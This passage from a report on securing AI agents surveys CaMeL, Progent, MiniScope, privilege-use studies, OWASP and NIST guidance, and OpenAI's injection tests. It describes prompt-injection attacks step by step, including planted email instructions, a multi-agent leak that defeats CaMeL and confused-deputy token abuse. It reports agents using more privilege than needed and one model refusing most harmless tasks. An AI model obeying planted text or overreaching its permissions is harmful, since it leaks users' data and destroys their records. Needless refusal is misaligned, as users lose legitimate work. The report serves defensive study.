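CaMeL restricts the assistant's actions, but it doesn't ensure that what the assistant tells the user is true. The stranger cannot make the assistant forward files, but he may be able to insert a false claim into the summary that a supplier has changed its bank account, and Dana might then make the payment herself. CaMeL also doesn't correct the planner's mistakes. If the planner interprets "tidy up my inbox" as deleting the newsletters, the interpreter will delete them unless a policy forbids it.

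Garby and colleagues report that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill as instructed in a file, which the attacker had changed. CaMeL's designers consider this outside their threat model, since the user did tell the agent to follow the file. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the planted words in the quotation as a successful attack. Both kinds of case also appear in tests of several similar systems. Garby and colleagues conclude that these cases reflect a limit of tracking where information comes from, rather than a flaw in any one design.

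The tracking also has gaps. A program can reveal a secret by not doing something. If it changes a value only when an account balance is low, an unchanged value shows that the balance is high, but CaMeL adds no tag when the change doesn't happen. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop that its tracking does not cover, so repeated refusals can gradually leak information.

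Another weakness of CaMeL is that it checks each call separately, as the agent makes it. Its policies therefore cannot naturally express a rule about the whole task, such as "every incident ticket must be closed before the agent finishes". It may also run most of a long task before detecting that the plan lacks a required approval. *CaMeLoT*, by Nikolaou and colleagues, translates the plan into a formal model and checks such rules before the agent calls any tool. If the plan breaks a rule, the planner gets an example of the violation and can try again.

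CaMeL has a more serious gap when agents delegate to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL: a coordinator, an agent that could query a database, and an agent that could send messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The testers had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address as well. The database agent and the coordinator both handled this text as data, as CaMeL requires. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treats everything in a request as coming from its user, so the planner added the email to the outside address to its plan.

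Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, no hierarchy of two or more such agents has control-flow integrity if any of its tools returns untrusted data. Their remedy gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and has the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with the two channels. The 0.2% probably understates the danger, because the benchmark's attacks were not designed to exploit the lack of control-flow integrity.

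### Permissions that follow the task

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent around a planner and an interpreter, whereas a permission system can sit between an existing agent and its tools. Such a system applies least privilege, which Surapani and colleagues break down into five levels: the tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the arguments of the call, the amount of data returned to the model, and the authority given to a sub-agent. Developers often restrict only the choice of tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits common agent frameworks, which let developers restrict the available tools but by default do not check whether each call is authorized.

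Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also checks a tool call's arguments. Its policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool under stated conditions, such as "allow Slack messages only to Alice". Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Nobody could write such a list by hand for every request, so a language model drafts the first policy from the user's request, before it has seen any outside text.

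Their main example is a kind of task that CaMeL can't handle. A user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, and the first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to Slack, so the drafting model proposes a new policy that also allows the agent to read emails and post messages. After the agent looks up the right Slack account, the model proposes another policy that restricts messages to that account.

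Progent treats these two changes differently. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that it allows nothing the old one did not. Any other change is an expansion. Progent classifies each change with an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a logical formula holds for all possible values. It applies narrowings automatically but requires approval for expansions. If planted text in one of the recent emails causes the drafting model to propose allowing outgoing email, the solver will classify the change as an expansion, regardless of how the model justifies it. The set of allowed actions therefore cannot grow without approval, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

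In tests with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, and Progent approved all of these automatically to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well GPT-4o drafts policies and is little evidence about the guarantee, which applies only if someone can refuse expansions. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, but that person was looking for attacks, and a busy office manager may be less alert.

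*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two objections to Progent. Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, which are easy to get wrong, and planted text may cause the update mechanism to relax those policies. The solver's check answers the second objection as long as the approver is careful. It doesn't answer the first, because the solver can prove that one policy is narrower than another but not that either is right for the task.

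*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses no language model for this judgement. It derives permissions from OAuth scopes, the named permissions that services such as Gmail already publish. Each scope covers a set of operations, and one scope is broader than another if it covers all the same operations and more. The agent submits its planned calls, and MiniScope looks for the set of scopes that minimizes Σ cost(v)·x_v, where x_v is 1 if it selects scope v and 0 if not, and cost(v) is based on the number of operations that the scope allows. At least one selected scope must cover each planned call. The calculation is needed because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one route.

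Under MiniScope, the agent starts with no permissions. When a plan needs more than the user has granted, MiniScope keeps the existing permissions, calculates the smallest addition needed and prompts the user, who can allow it once, for the session or always, or refuse. The agent never holds the real credentials, so it cannot bypass this check. In one example, a user asks for a reply to the latest email, which contains a planted instruction to delete the email afterwards. When the agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope prompts the user for full access to the mailbox. That is broad access for a simple reply, and the user refuses.

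Language models did worse at finding the smallest set of permissions. Commercial models got it right 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. MiniScope's own answer is the smallest only under its chosen measure of cost. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether that answer is unique. If two sets of scopes would both work and neither contains the other, choosing between them is a matter of judgement, which the formula hides.

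MiniScope's larger weakness is that its permissions are coarse. If Dana allows her assistant to send email for the session, MiniScope will not block an email whose recipient was changed by the stranger's text, because the permission covers that email too. Progent could block it with a rule about recipients, but a person or a model has to write that rule correctly. Finer permissions stop more attacks but create more chances for error. Even with coarse permissions, MiniScope interrupts the user often. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, its confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user.

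*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a dilemma: an agent needs authority that can change to be useful, but the more consequential changes must not happen freely. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, suggest splitting a task at the point where it needs more power. If a user asks an agent to find duplicate records, show them and delete the one the user approves, the agent first gets permission only to read. Once the user has picked a record, the agent gets permission to delete that record only. These permissions come from the user's own messages, never from attachments or web pages. They can narrow the agent's standing permissions but not widen them.

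In 306 trials with real models, the system carried out no unsafe action. It still accepted authority that it should have refused, at rates of 9% to 27%, in drafts it did not execute. Tightening the checks removed these drafts but also blocked a good deal of legitimate work.

### How agents use the privileges they have

These systems would matter less if agents handled broad access sensibly. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using GrantBox, a sandbox that connects agents to real services instead of simulated ones. It includes 122 tools for managing cloud servers, databases, email, files and the like. A language model generated 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones, which it then rewrote to sound like a natural part of the work. The researchers combined each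 ordinary request with five random malicious ones, giving 500 attacks per model in each of two modes.

On average, 84.80% of the attacks succeeded against the four models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-v3. The rate was 90.55% when the agent chose each step as it went and 79.05% when it wrote a plan first. Planning first lowered the rate for three of the models but not for DeepSeek-v3. CaMeL also has the agent plan first, but its interpreter enforces the plan, whereas these agents could depart from theirs. That enforcement probably explains much of the difference between 79% and the near-zero rates in CaMeL's tests, although the attacks and models also differed.

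The 84.80% figure is not a measure of the risk facing a typical firm, because the testers designed the scenarios to be hard, added no defences, and used models that are no longer the newest. Attacks also counted as successes whether they destroyed data or only mislabelled unfinished tasks. The agents were more suspicious of the most destructive requests, especially when they had planned first, and often asked for confirmation.

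An agent may also use more privilege than it needs when no attacker is present. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 simulated scenarios to measure how often this happens. Each scenario offered three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, and any of the six could do the job. For example, an agent answering a question about a calendar might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that can also open emails and files. Two language models and human reviewers checked that the low-privilege tools were sufficient.

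Six of the 11 models used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst, the small open model Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The problem got worse when the testers made the weaker tools return temporary faults, such as connection errors, which more privileges would not fix. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in only five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two. Yang and colleagues count any such switch as excessive while an untried weaker tool remains. That standard is strict, since a person might also give up on weaker tools after two failures, but an administrator would still want to know that connection errors lead an agent to use broader access.

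General safety training did not reliably teach models to prefer weaker tools, and prompt instructions helped only a little once tools began to fail. After training aimed specifically at this problem, models chose stronger tools much less often. Goel's small experiment suggests that the agent's surrounding permissions matter too. In the two scenarios where the agent's commands or scripts could reach secrets, the agent exposed or used them in all ten unprotected runs.

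### Guarantees outside the model or better models

Researchers disagree about how much to invest in this kind of enforcement. Those who favour it do not want security to depend on a model's judgement. Garby and colleagues describe screening text for malicious content as an arms race in which attackers respond to each new detector by finding a way around it. The best reason for their view is that repeated attempts can eventually fool a model but cannot change a fixed program. If the program run by Dana's assistant has no step for forwarding files, the stranger cannot add one, however many emails they send.

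The opposing view is that better-trained models, with monitoring to catch what they miss, will be enough. The best argument for it is that security often depends on meaning, which fixed rules cannot judge. When the user has told the agent to make a payment by following a file, the real instructions and the attacker's both come from that file and ask for the same kind of action. Garby and colleagues accept that an agent could tell them apart only by recognizing that the content was suspicious. A good model might do that, and might also notice that Dana would not want her newsletters deleted.

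Recent results give this view some support. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against the older GPT-4.1 when it had no added protection, whereas none of 949 succeeded against GPT-5.5. Someone who expects this progress to continue can fairly ask why a firm should accept an assistant that fails at half or more of its tasks to stop attacks that the next model will resist anyway. A firm that finds the restrictions too annoying may switch them off.

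Advocates of enforcement reply that a clean score on a known benchmark proves little, and Peters-Gill and colleagues themselves warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks in the test. Training can also make a model less useful. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the same benchmark, perhaps because the setting looked like a security test. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) found that harnesses can raise the authority of untrusted text, which undermines a model trained to rank instructions by their source. Monitoring may also come too late for irreversible actions.

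The advocates of enforcement have the stronger case for such actions, and a firm can apply strict rules to payments and outgoing files without applying them to everything. When the task is to follow the instructions in a document, no rule described here can replace the model's judgement, so the firm has to rely on the model or on a person.

The two approaches also complement each other in practice. CaMeL's guarantees tend to come with a smaller drop in completed tasks as training improves the models. Enforcement in turn blocks many of the attacks that training fails to stop. When Shi and colleagues added Progent to Claude Sonnet 4, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. With Meta's specially trained SecAlign-70B, it fell from 4.8% to 0.3%.

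## How OWASP and NIST gathered expert judgement on agent security

Few firms can run tests like Gray Swan's or rebuild an agent around CaMeL, so most will rely on published guidance to decide what to require of an agent. Two of the main publishers are OWASP, whose contributors write free lists of software risks and defences, and NIST, whose standards many companies follow even when the law doesn't require it. Both consulted large numbers of experts on agents in 2025 and 2026. OWASP drafted a list and had a named board review it, while NIST asked the public questions and summarized the answers.

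### The ten risks on OWASP's list

OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on December 10, 2025, after more than a year of research and review. OWASP credits contributions from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organizations and technology companies. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by the project's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, reports hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) names NIST, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, Airbus, JPMorgan and Microsoft among those consulted.

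| Risk | What goes wrong | Incident named in the launch post |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Planted text replaces the user's goal with an attacker's | EchoLeak (Microsoft Copilot) |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent does harm with tools it may use | Amazon Q |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent inherits or passes on too much authority | None |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, model or other component is malicious | GitHub's tools for agents |
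| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False information in the agent's memory steers later tasks | Google Gemini |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None |
| 8. Cascading failures | One error spreads through a chain of agents | None |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because the agent sounds convincing | None |
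| 10. Rogue agents | A misaligned or compromised agent departs from its purpose | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that these "are not theoretical risks", but they name no incident in their post for four of the ten, including the third. Sotiropoulos's slides illustrate those four with scenarios that appear to be invented.

The risks also overlap. If the stranger's email worked on Dana's assistant, that one attack would hijack the assistant's goal, misuse its email tool and exploit her authority. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a longer chain that runs from a hijacked goal through tool misuse and cascading failures to a person who trusts the agent too much. A firm that has dealt with seven of the ten risks has therefore not necessarily removed 70% of the danger.

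### Goal hijacking, tool misuse and privilege abuse

Goal hijacking is the usual result of a successful prompt injection. Sotiropoulos explains that attackers hide new goals in PDFs, emails, retrieved documents or the output of other agents. In his example, a variant of EchoLeak, an attacker sends a firm an email with a hidden request for the full conversation and its earlier attachments. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarize the thread, the agent sends the material outside the firm.

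Against EchoLeak, Sotiropoulos recommends least privilege designed for agents, content checks, monitoring, and separation of duties, so that no single agent can complete a dangerous sequence alone. More generally, he also recommends signed goals and input filters, which he calls "intent firewalls". A digital signature could show that a goal came from the user, but the model would still read the planted text and might follow it. Attackers can keep rephrasing their text to get past filters, a weakness David C described. Separation of duties looks the most dependable of these measures because it can still work after an attacker has fooled a model.

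Tool misuse is harder to detect because the agent causes harm with tools it is allowed to use. Sotiropoulos imagines a tool that accepts requests in ordinary language, such as one to clear out old items and summarize the result. An attacker supplies input that leads the agent to treat valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then uses its permitted email tool to send the summary and the affected data outside the firm. Each call complies with the policy, so checking permissions doesn't reveal the attack.

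The most relevant advice for this case is to use strict tool scopes, sandboxing and approval for each action. A sandbox would not help much, because the agent is supposed to change that database. Approval might not either, since a busy person may well agree to a request to delete 40 old records. A narrower deletion tool that checked each record's date itself would help more, because it would not rely on the agent to decide which records are old.

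Identity and privilege abuse occurs when an agent inherits more authority than it should have. Agents often reuse credentials from their context, their memory or a tool's response, and may pass them to other agents. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a coding assistant with a powerful token for managing a firm's code repositories. When the assistant hands over a task, the token leaks to a less privileged agent that should never have had it. An attacker can then exploit the second agent as a confused deputy, sending it a request that leads it to use the token to delete a private repository or make it public.

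The recommended defence is to tie each token to one workflow and have software recheck authorization throughout the task. The leaked token would then be useless outside the original job. Ordinary software can enforce this whatever the model does. Surapani and colleagues found that OAuth permissions do not record what a task is for, and this defence would narrow that gap.

OWASP also proposes a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic describes as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. It extends least privilege, which limits what an agent can access, by also limiting how much the agent decides alone. For example, Dana's assistant might keep its permission to send mail but have to show her each draft first.

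Sotiropoulos's slides give no figures for how much any of these measures reduces successful attacks. A firm that can afford only two of them would have to choose using other evidence, such as the tests of CaMeL and Progent.

### The Expert Review Board

After the contributors finished, an 11-member Expert Review Board evaluated the list. Apostol Vassilev came from NIST, Vasilios Mavroudis and Josh Collier from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for AI research, and Peter Bryan and Dan Jones from Microsoft's AI red team. Others worked for Cisco, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, the security firm Aquia and Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. The last member, Alejandro Saucedo, advises UN and EU bodies. OWASP's press release lists the European Commission among the bodies represented on the board, but Saucedo's advisory role is the only link to the EU visible in the published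 list of members.

The board members clearly know the subject, but what they did as a board is much less clear. Sotiropoulos describes their role as "additional oversight", and the launch post credits them with guidance, feedback and insights. Neither of these documents nor the press release gives the criteria they used, any record of a vote, the changes they asked for or any declaration of their interests. The first risk is "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in the press release and "Agent Goal Hijack" in the launch post, so someone probably renamed it late in the process, but the documents don't show whether the board was involved.

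The missing declarations matter because seven of the 11 members worked for companies that sell technology or security services, and a list of agent risks helps to sell products that address those risks. This does not make the list wrong, since many of the people who know most about attacks on agents work for such companies, and members would damage their own reputations by endorsing a bad list. But readers could more easily trust the board if they knew, for example, whether Zenity's chief technology officer had argued for including a risk that Zenity's products address.

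Five of the 11 also supplied endorsements for the press release, where they appear among quotations from vendors. Vassilev called the guidance "timely, technically sound, and immediately actionable". The launch post quotes strong praise from one outside reviewer, an unnamed national cybersecurity agency. These documents do not show whether anyone on the board disagreed with part of the list.

### Votes, incidents and a new control standard

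OWASP has a separate list for language-model applications in general, which it had always ranked by practitioners' votes. For the 2026 edition, dated August 3 (OWASP, 2026), the project also used incident records. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built classifiers to sort the incidents into categories, and 6,639 had enough detail to be sorted. According to Cyber Security News, the vote counted for roughly 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%.

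Suppose OWASP scored each risk from 0 to 1 on votes (V) and on incidents (D), and combined the two as 0.75V + 0.25D. A risk with the highest vote score and no incidents would score 0.75. A risk with the highest incident score would need a vote score above two-thirds to beat it. The actual formula may differ, but with weights like these, incidents could change the order mainly among risks with similar vote scores.

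Prompt injection ranked first again. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few recorded incidents involve it, and the headline of Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) claims that the top risk almost missed the list. Practitioners may be overrating a famous problem. But the records may also understate it, because victims may never learn that their assistant forwarded a file, and a vulnerability database may list the software fault rather than the planted text that exploited it. Incident counts also ignore severity. Given the results of the Gray Swan competitions, the voters were probably right to keep prompt injection near the top, but the incident data does little to support them.

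The two kinds of evidence agreed better on excessive agency, which means giving an application more power to act than it needs. The risk rose from sixth in the 2025 edition to third in the ranking given by Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Michael Bargury, Zenity's representative on the agentic list's review board, called it the risk on which experts and the record agree most clearly. Some other risks moved further. Unbounded consumption, the uncontrolled use of computing resources, rose from tenth to sixth, and improper output handling, in which other software uses a model's output without proper checks, fell from fifth to tenth.

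In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had also received an Agent Control Standard as a donation. A standard could be more useful to a buyer than a list of risks, because a product either meets a requirement or does not, but the announcement lists no requirements. OWASP says only that the standard extends its guidance toward "practical runtime enforcement", meaning controls that act while the agent is running. This could mean anything from a simple list of permitted tools to checks on every argument of every call, and the previous section showed how much that difference matters. The announcement also doesn't name the donor or any reviewers. WitnessAI, which became a sponsor of the project at the same time, praised the standard as an important step.

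### NIST's questions and the answers

NIST published its request for information on January 8, 2026, and accepted comments until March 9. The request covered agents that can make lasting changes outside their own system. It excluded ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

NIST sorted its questions into five groups. The first covered which threats are unique to agents, how they vary with the model, harness and tools, and what new ones arise when several agents work together. The second covered which controls work, how mature they are, and whether some established cybersecurity practices might be unsuitable for agents. The third covered measurement, including how to assess a particular system when not every threat applies to it, and how to detect an incident after deployment. The fourth covered how to restrict and monitor the places where agents act, and whether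 firms can yet undo an agent's unwanted actions. The last covered research, government help and other countries' approaches.

NIST's process was more open than OWASP's board review. NIST promised to post every relevant comment received by the deadline without redaction, so anyone can compare its summary with the originals. But because the comments would be public, NIST also had to warn commenters to leave out confidential business information, and a company is unlikely to describe its worst failure in public. It can more comfortably describe its own products, as Anthropic did when it presented its plan reviews, approval steps and adjustable tool permissions.

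Riggs, Hamin and colleagues summarized the responses to NIST in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5), published in May 2026. Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to provide practical guidance, help organizations share information and promote standards.

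Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed the comments in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, written for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, and counted over 80 substantive ones. Commenters generally considered indirect prompt injection the main threat and did not accept a model's own refusals as a sufficient control. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. The most common recommendation was to combine least privilege, isolation and runtime controls. Many also wanted the need for human approval to depend on the stakes. Docusign, the contract-signing company, gave the example of an agent that renews a million-dollar contract with no checkpoint.

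Some of this agreement follows from the questions NIST asked. It wanted to know which threats are unique to agents and how far they hinder adoption, so anyone who thought agents posed no unique threats and saw no effect on adoption had little reason to respond. Many commenters also sell agents or products to secure them. The agreement on controls outside the model is more convincing, because developers such as Perplexity admitted that a better model would not be enough.

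The experts behind the OWASP and NIST documents also overlap. Vassilev and Hyrum Anderson, both members of OWASP's board, co-wrote NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) with Maia Hamin, who also co-wrote AI 800-5. Ideas also pass between the two efforts. GoDaddy implemented an OWASP proposal for an agent naming service, then recommended such a service to NIST. Agreement between OWASP's list and NIST's commenters therefore does not come from two fully independent sources.

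### Extending old frameworks or writing new ones

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the commenters most often wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, wanted NIST to add sections on agents to documents such as SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Firms that already organize their security around that catalogue could then cover agents without starting a second programme.

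Other commenters thought agents were too different for this to be enough. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, told NIST that threats to agents differ in kind from threats to ordinary software, and that indirect injection has no counterpart in conventional security. That goes too far, because Hardy described a confused deputy long before language models existed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposed a new technical architecture for overseeing agents at runtime, intervening, and reporting incidents. It also proposed a framework for deciding who gets access to AI with advanced hacking abilities.

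Trade associations were more worried about rules of any kind. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, warned that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without making anyone much safer. Cybersecurity Dive reports that BSA, a software trade group, argued that agents' unpredictable behaviour makes them hard to control with rule-based security. BSA and the commenters who wanted fixed rules outside the model can both be right, because a rule can prevent Dana's assistant from sending files to strangers even if nobody can predict which steps it will choose.

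The dispute over frameworks is also narrower than it first appears. Anthropic and Microsoft both pointed out that existing definitions of a security incident do not fit harm caused by an authorized agent. If Dana's assistant deletes a customer's records with a valid token and no attacker involved, a team trained to look for intruders may see nothing to investigate. Microsoft still favoured extending the old frameworks. That makes sense for permissions and isolation, where the old controls already work and mainly need stricter settings. For incidents, NIST would have to change the definition of a failure, which is closer to writing a new framework.

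NIST has since done some of both. Following a May workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of the agency's incident-response guidelines as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses in place of "AI".) In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary incident practices, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition of its attack taxonomy, this time focused on agents, with comments open until December 18.

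Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that such documents stay voluntary in practice. Courts may treat a NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care, government buyers may write it into contracts, and insurers may demand it. NIST's choice of design can therefore decide which companies prosper. Several commenters want agents to have verifiable digital identities, and some are promoting their own systems as the basis. If NIST adopted one of these, every competitor would have to build around it. Wallsten and Oh Lam do not expect one company to capture the process, because the commenters work on many different parts of the technology. That variety is less of a safeguard against interests the companies share, such as avoiding strict requirements.

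### How commenters would measure safeguards

Commenters agreed more on which safeguards to use than on how to tell whether they work. Google asked for benchmarks made for agents. CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation cited research in which adaptive attacks got past defences more than 90% of the time, which suggests that such benchmarks would need to include adaptive attacks. Two industry coalitions, in comments published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, reported that adversarial tests often find failures within minutes and that fixed frameworks fall behind. The Future of Life Institute warned against certifying components one at a time, because a system can behave harmfully even when each part passes. The leak that Peters-Gill and colleagues found between agents protected by CaMeL is an example.

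Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) focuses on reliability and draws on its researchers' own studies of agents. As Wallsten and Oh Lam summarize the argument, critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, well above what agents then offered.

Demonstrating such figures would take a lot of testing. Suppose a tester wants to be 95% confident that an agent fails in no more than one task in 1,000. If the tasks are independent and typical of real work, the agent must complete about 3,000 without a failure, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. For a 99.999% success rate, the number rises to about 300,000, and the tester may have to start again whenever the developer changes the model. Even then, the result would cover only ordinary errors, because attackers look for unusual cases.

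Evaluators also need records of what agents do after release, to supplement the tests done before it. CSET, the software company Splunk and the nonprofit Partnership on AI all told NIST that standards for logging and observing agents are underdeveloped. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a public database of AI vulnerabilities, like the one for ordinary software. About 14% of the incidents OWASP collected for its 2026 list lacked enough detail to classify, which supports these requests.

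### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

In June 2026, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI published its own guidance. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) draws on discussions with security experts inside and outside the member companies. The brief does not name them or record any disagreement, so readers know even less about its reviewers than about OWASP's board. (Schmidt Sciences, RAND and Palo Alto Networks also brought experts together, at a workshop in 2025.)

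The brief groups controls into four layers: the model, the surrounding system, the harness and the tools. It distinguishes deterministic controls, which apply a fixed rule every time, from probabilistic ones, such as classifiers that catch only some attacks. It recommends using both and warns against relying on detection alone. The Forum was one of NIST's commenters, so it is unsurprising that they gave much the same advice.

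Its most practical advice comes from Simon Willison, who identified a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data to anyone who can get it to read their text. Meta has proposed that no agent should have all three. Dana's assistant has them, but her firm could limit it to mail from trusted senders, restrict which messages it can see, or let it write only to approved recipients. Any of these would make the stranger's attack much harder, and Dana can check such a rule without understanding how the model works. The rule would not stop the assistant from deleting her newsletters, since that requires no external communication.

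The Forum is more candid about human approval than many vendors are. It acknowledges that people may click through requests without reading them, which creates an "illusion of oversight", and that many agent security issues lack standard benchmarks or methods for adversarial testing. However, its brief overstates CaMeL's protection by saying that untrusted data "cannot silently hijack commands" because the system always knows where each piece of data came from. The leak between protected agents is a counterexample.

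The Forum also says that developers share responsibility for security with deployers, toolmakers and users, and that the possible damage grows with the permissions a user grants. This is true, but also convenient for developers. Dana can refuse a permission only if the product lets her and explains what the permission allows.

### Judging guidance without examining a system

None of these bodies examined a configured system of the kind Zhu and Cai describe, so a critic could object that they reviewed no safeguards at all. OWASP's board evaluated a document, NIST's staff summarized comments, and the Forum's experts discussed practices. Dana's firm could believe it was following the advice on least privilege and still give her assistant too much access. The Forum's description of CaMeL shows how an error can remain after expert discussion when the experts don't test what they describe.

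Defenders of this work can reply that testers need to know what to look for. A tester unaware of memory poisoning might examine an agent for a single session and miss an attack that takes effect weeks later. Reviewers of guidance can also draw on more cases than any single test provides, and examining one product could not have shown that excessive agency was a leading problem across thousands of incidents. A test result may also no longer hold once the developer replaces the model, while advice to keep private data away from agents that read strangers' mail will probably last longer.

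The NIST centre that issued the request also ran the hijacking tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and NIST said the comments may inform its future evaluations. OWASP offers a practice application that people can attack to learn about agent security, and Sotiropoulos recommends regular red-teaming.

The reply justifies writing guidance, but an endorsement of that guidance is still not evidence about a product. The 2026 list made some progress by treating incidents as evidence that could count against the experts' opinions. These incidents show which risks are common, but a firm also needs to know which defences work. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar agents with and without a recommended measure, as Shi and colleagues did for Progent.

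The difference will matter more if companies begin to advertise that they follow the guidance. Alongside the agentic list, OWASP launched an "Adoption Challenge" that offers recognition and certification to organizations that apply the list. Dana could infer from a certificate based on a firm's policies that someone there had read the list, but she wouldn't know whether her assistant would forward her files unless the certifier had tried to make it do so.

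## How OpenAI reviewed the safeguards of ChatGPT agent

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, its reviewers could use the product itself, whereas OWASP's board and NIST's staff worked from documents. OpenAI published some of the reviewers' results. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the agent as a combination of two earlier products, Operator, which worked in a remote web browser, and deep research, which carried out long searches and wrote reports. The new agent also had a terminal for running code and could connect to a user's other accounts, such as Google Drive. With access to Dana's mail and files, it would have been in much the same position as her imaginary assistant.

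OpenAI listed three risks specific to the product. Planted text might make the agent leak data or take actions the user did not want (prompt injection), the agent might make a mistake such as buying the wrong item, and a user might ask it to do something harmful. The company acknowledged that prompt injection could do more damage than in earlier products because this agent had more tools available at once. It reviewed the risk of biological and chemical weapons separately and at much greater length.

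### Training against planted instructions

OpenAI trained the model to disregard instructions in the content it reads, then measured how often it disregarded them. Three of the four tests also covered two versions of Operator, built on the older models GPT-4o and o3.

| Share of cases in which the agent resisted | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3) | Operator (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser | 99.5% | Not given | Not given |
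| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Theft of data the agent would have to fetch | 67% | 75% | 58% |

ChatGPT agent was better than either version of Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but it was worse than the o3 version at protecting data. In the last test, it failed a third of the time. The card does not explain the decline or give the number of cases. If there were only 100, an eight-point gap could easily be due to chance.

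OpenAI based the visual-browser tests on scenarios that its red-teamers had found, so they were probably harder than what most users would meet, and the 67% result does not mean that a third of real attacks would succeed. The 99.5% result is less reassuring than it looks because it came from synthetic examples, which were probably easier than real attacks. CAISI's work with AgentDojo showed that a model can do much worse when skilled people write attacks for it. As OpenAI notes, all four tests measured the model alone, so readers cannot tell how many of the failures its other safeguards would have caught.

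### Monitors, supervision and restricted tools

OpenAI backed up the model with several automated monitors and filters that it could update quickly when it learned of a new attack. It did not publish their detection or false alarm rates. Several outside cybersecurity firms also tried to hijack the agent, but OpenAI withheld the details to avoid guiding future attackers.

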